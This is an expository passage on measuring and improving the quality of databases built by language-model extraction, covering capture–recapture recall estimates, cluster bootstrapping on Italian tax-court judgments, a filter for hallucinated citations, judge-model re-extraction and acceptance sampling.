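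total = cases already on the list or found in both places + new cases in the sample ÷ share of the population sampled.

Suppose a database has 10,000 correct records from 1,000 papers. People read 50 random papers (5%) and find 60 facts that the model missed. The estimated number of missing facts is 60 ÷ 0.05 = 1,200, and recall is 10,000 ÷ 11,200 ≈ 89%. If each omission were independent of the others, the margin of error on the 1,200 would be about 300. The margin is usually wider because difficult papers tend to have several omissions each.

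This calculation assumes the readers miss nothing. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a model recorded 41 survival events from breast cancer records, while manual review recorded 11. The study suggests that people working through many charts may overlook deaths mentioned in scattered places. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites typical error rates of 15% to more than 40% when one person extracts data, and reports finding errors even after two people had extracted data independently.

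### Comparing two lists

Two independent lists allow an estimate of the facts that both missed. Suppose one extraction finds 80 facts, another finds 70, and 60 are on both lists. Together they contain 90 different facts. The second extraction found 60 of the first one's 80, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the facts, the total is 70 ÷ 0.75. In general, with *a* and *b* facts on the two lists and *c* on both,

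total ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *c* = 80 × 70 ÷ 60 ≈ 93.

About 3 facts are therefore missing from both lists. The estimated recall is 86% for the first extraction, 75% for the second and 96% for the two combined.

Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch. The mathematician George Pólya suggested the formula in 1975 for misprints found by two proofreaders. If the proofreaders find shares *p* and *q* of *e* misprints, their counts are *a* ≈ *pe* and *b* ≈ *qe*. If they work independently, the number found by both is *c* ≈ *pqe*, so *ab* ÷ *c* ≈ *e*. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimate is usually close when there are very many misprints, but the proof gives no guarantee for a total as small as 93.

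*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that reduces bias in small samples and gives a margin of error. For the example, the estimate is

(81 × 71) ÷ 61 − 1 ≈ 93.3,

with a margin of

1.96 × √(81 × 71 × 20 × 10 ÷ (61² × 62)) ≈ 4.4.

The interval runs from 89 to 98, although the total cannot be below 90 because the two extractions have already found that many.

The formula also assumes that every listed fact is correct and that the auditor recognises every match. If the auditor missed five matches because the wording differed, *c* would be 55 and the estimate would rise to 102. An invented fact on only one list also raises the estimate.

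### When both lists miss the same facts

The estimate is too low when both extractions miss facts for the same reason. If the paper in the example had 20 more facts in a figure that neither extraction could read, the two lists would not change. The estimate would still be 93, but the true total would be about 113.

The same bias arises when some facts are harder to find than others. In the next example, two extractions each find 80% of the easy facts and 20% of the hard ones, independently within each group.

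| Facts | Total | Found by each extraction | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 34 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34 ≈ 74, so it misses about a quarter of the facts.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease registers. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the doctors who code a diagnosis in the French hospital database are often also responsible for reporting the case to other registers. A case in one source is therefore more likely to be in another. The review recommends using at least three sources, because researchers cannot detect dependence between two sources from those sources alone. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes a warning that researchers cannot directly test the assumption that sources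 are independent.

For extracted records, a third run of the same model would probably miss the same facts as the first two, so a person or a conventional program would make a better third source. Reading randomly chosen documents also avoids the problem because chance alone determines which documents are sampled, a point Doerfler and colleagues make about patients.

### Measuring recall on court judgments

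*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions by having people read whole sources. DeepSeek V3 had converted 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments into records, one for each legal issue the court decided. Two experts with doctorates in tax law audited 50 randomly chosen judgments, listing the issues in each before looking at the model's output. Both read the same 20 judgments, and each read 15 more alone.

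| Result on 35 judgments per expert | Against first expert | Against second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Issues the expert listed | 73 | 62 |
| Precision (95% interval) | 94.4% (87.9–100%) | 94.4% (88.0–100%) |
| Recall (95% interval) | 69.9% (54.2–87.5%) | 82.3% (67.9–96.2%) |

Across all 50 judgments, the model extracted 78 issues, and all but 4 were on the experts' lists. An audit of the records alone would have found about 95% of them correct. But the experts had listed 98 different issues, and the model had found 74 of them, a recall of 75.5%. If only the issues that both experts agreed on are counted in the shared judgments, the total falls to 88 and recall rises to 84.1%.

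The prompt caused some of the omissions because it asked for the main issues, "typically one or two". Average recall per judgment was 86% and 92% for the two experts, so the omissions were concentrated in a few judgments with many issues.

To calculate the intervals, Piccioli and colleagues resampled whole judgments, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw as many judgments as the sample contains, putting each one back before the next draw. Some appear more than once and others not at all.
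2. Calculate precision and recall for the judgments drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

Resampling keeps all issues from one judgment together, so the interval accounts for errors that occur together. Resampling issues individually would have made the intervals too narrow.

The researchers also ran the model a second time with the same settings. The two runs produced 78 and 83 issues, of which 63 matched. Capture–recapture gives an estimated total of 78 × 83 ÷ 63 ≈ 103, close to the 98 that the experts listed. But the runs included false issues. If each run had four and none of them matched, the estimate would fall to 74 × 79 ÷ 63 ≈ 93. The first estimate may be close to the experts' count only because false issues and missed matches raised it, while issues that both runs tended to miss lowered it.

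### A filter for invented citations

Each record also lists the laws and court decisions behind the ruling. A mechanical filter accepts a citation if its text appears in the judgment, if a parser finds the same standard identifier there, or if its number and year appear close together. Legal principles, such as proportionality, must appear in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles the experts had approved.

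The experts classed 31 of 264 citations as hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of these, along with 7 valid citations. This left 2 hallucinations among 228 citations, cutting the hallucination rate from 11.7% to 0.9%. Both remaining hallucinations matched a number and year in the judgment but named the wrong court.

The original 11.7% includes 12 phrases that were in the judgments but were not recognised legal principles, so only 19 citations (7.2%) were missing from the source. The filter also can't detect whether a real citation belongs to the issue in the record. After filtering, the experts considered only about 73% of the remaining citations relevant to their issues, and the model still missed 19% to 30% of the relevant ones.

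A conventional parser could find many of those omissions. On 31 judgments, the parser alone found 96% of the first expert's relevant citations and 88% of the second's, compared with 77% and 78% for the model. The parser also listed more irrelevant citations, so its output is more useful as a list of candidates than as a finished record.

### Correcting more than the sample

Correcting only the records in an audit sample barely improves the database. Suppose 500 of 10,000 records are wrong, and experts check 400 records and correct the 20 errors they find. The other 480 errors remain, and the error rate falls from 5% to 4.8%.

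If the same error appears several times in a sample, the remaining records probably contain many more. A developer should then change the prompt, schema or program, rerun the affected documents and have experts check a fresh random sample. Checking only the old errors would show whether the change fixed them, but not whether it caused new ones. Even an unchanged system can produce different records when run again. In the two identical runs on court judgments, 15 of the first run's 78 issues had no match in the second.

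*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of auditing and repair. The system it presents looks for hallucinations in the logs of research agents, which are models that plan searches, read the results and write a report. Two annotators checked about 8,800 claims, actions and other small units from 20 logs, which took 25 to 50 person-hours per pass. After each round, the researchers used the labels the annotators agreed on to revise the system's prompts.

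| Round | Units with discrepancies | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | Mostly critical |
| 2 | about 46% | Mostly moderate |
| 3 | about 4% | Minor |

The improvement is large, but all three rounds appear to have used the same 20 logs. The prompts may suit those logs better than new ones, so the rate on other logs could be higher than 4%. The final rating of "clean" is also hard to reconcile with the count. It allows at most five minor discrepancies per log, while 4% of about 440 units is roughly 18.

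### Extracting failed records again

A system can also repair records one at a time. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,711 findings from security reports on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. A program looked for empty fields where the report contained related keywords, such as words about how to fix the flaw. The model then extracted those fields again.

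A judge model checked each record for invented content, missing code and summaries in place of exact wording. If a record failed, the extraction model received the judge's criticism and tried again. The system dropped any record that still failed after three attempts.

Two of the researchers later reviewed 400 of the finished records and gave them an average score of 4.76 out of 5, but this score doesn't cover the records that were dropped. Dropping a bad record can raise precision, but it also lowers recall if the finding was real. Complicated findings may be the most likely to fail three times, so the database could lose the cases that matter most to its users. A log of dropped records would let an auditor go back to those reports and extract the findings by hand.

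### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes a developer only needs to decide whether a batch of records is good enough to release. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, a method from industrial quality control. An expert checks a fixed number of randomly chosen records, and the developer accepts the batch if the number of errors doesn't exceed a set limit.

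Take a sample of 100 and a limit of 2 errors. For a large batch with error rate *e*, the chance of acceptance is the chance of finding 0, 1 or 2 errors:

(1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *e* × (1 − *e*)⁹⁹ + 4,950 × *e*² × (1 − *e*)⁹⁸.

| Error rate of the batch | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 3% | 42% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 8% | 1% |

If a 1% error rate is acceptable and 5% is not, this rule rejects 8% of batches with 1% errors and accepts 12% of batches with 5% errors. Statisticians call these the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. Reducing them to at most 5% and 10% requires a sample of 132 with a limit of 3 errors. For small batches, the calculation should allow for the share of the batch that the expert has checked. The original rule would accept a batch of 300 with 15 errors about 7% of the time, not 12%.

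Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. It can need fewer because it only decides whether to accept a batch, without estimating the batch's error rate. The chance that an accepted batch is bad can be higher than the 12%, because it also depends on how many batches were bad to begin with. If nine in ten batches had 5% errors and the rest had 1%, more than half of the accepted batches would be bad.

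The developer must also fix a rejected batch before testing it again. An unchanged batch with 5% errors would have about a 47% chance of passing at least one of five tests on new samples. As with other audits, this calculation assumes that errors are independent.

### What should auditors publish?

Readers can recheck an audit only if they can see the individual decisions. Zhan and colleagues kept a spreadsheet with one row per unit, containing its verdict and the annotator's notes. The table applies the same idea to the superconductor record with an association error, but the audit details are invented.

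| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Record | YBa2Cu3O7, 39 K |
| Evidence | "MgB2 becomes superconducting at 39 K and YBa2Cu3O7 at 92 K" |
| First expert's verdict | Wrong entity |
| Second expert's verdict | Wrong entity |
| Proposed correction | 92 K |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 10 |
| Versions | Source file, model, prompt, schema and codebook |

Readers can use the chance of selection to calculate weighted error rates, and the versions to check whether the verdict still applies after a rerun. A proposed correction should appear beside the original value instead of replacing it, since some of the corrections in the chemistry study were wrong. To support a claim about recall, auditors also need to publish every fact that people found in each document and list the documents where they found none.

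Piccioli and colleagues published the experts' annotations, the model's output before and after the citation filter, both runs on the 50 judgments, and the code that reproduces their results. Another researcher can use these to match the issues again or calculate recall under a different rule. Zhang and colleagues plan to collect corrections through a public issue tracker. Such reports can help repair a database, but they can't provide its error rate, because users choose which records to look at and report.
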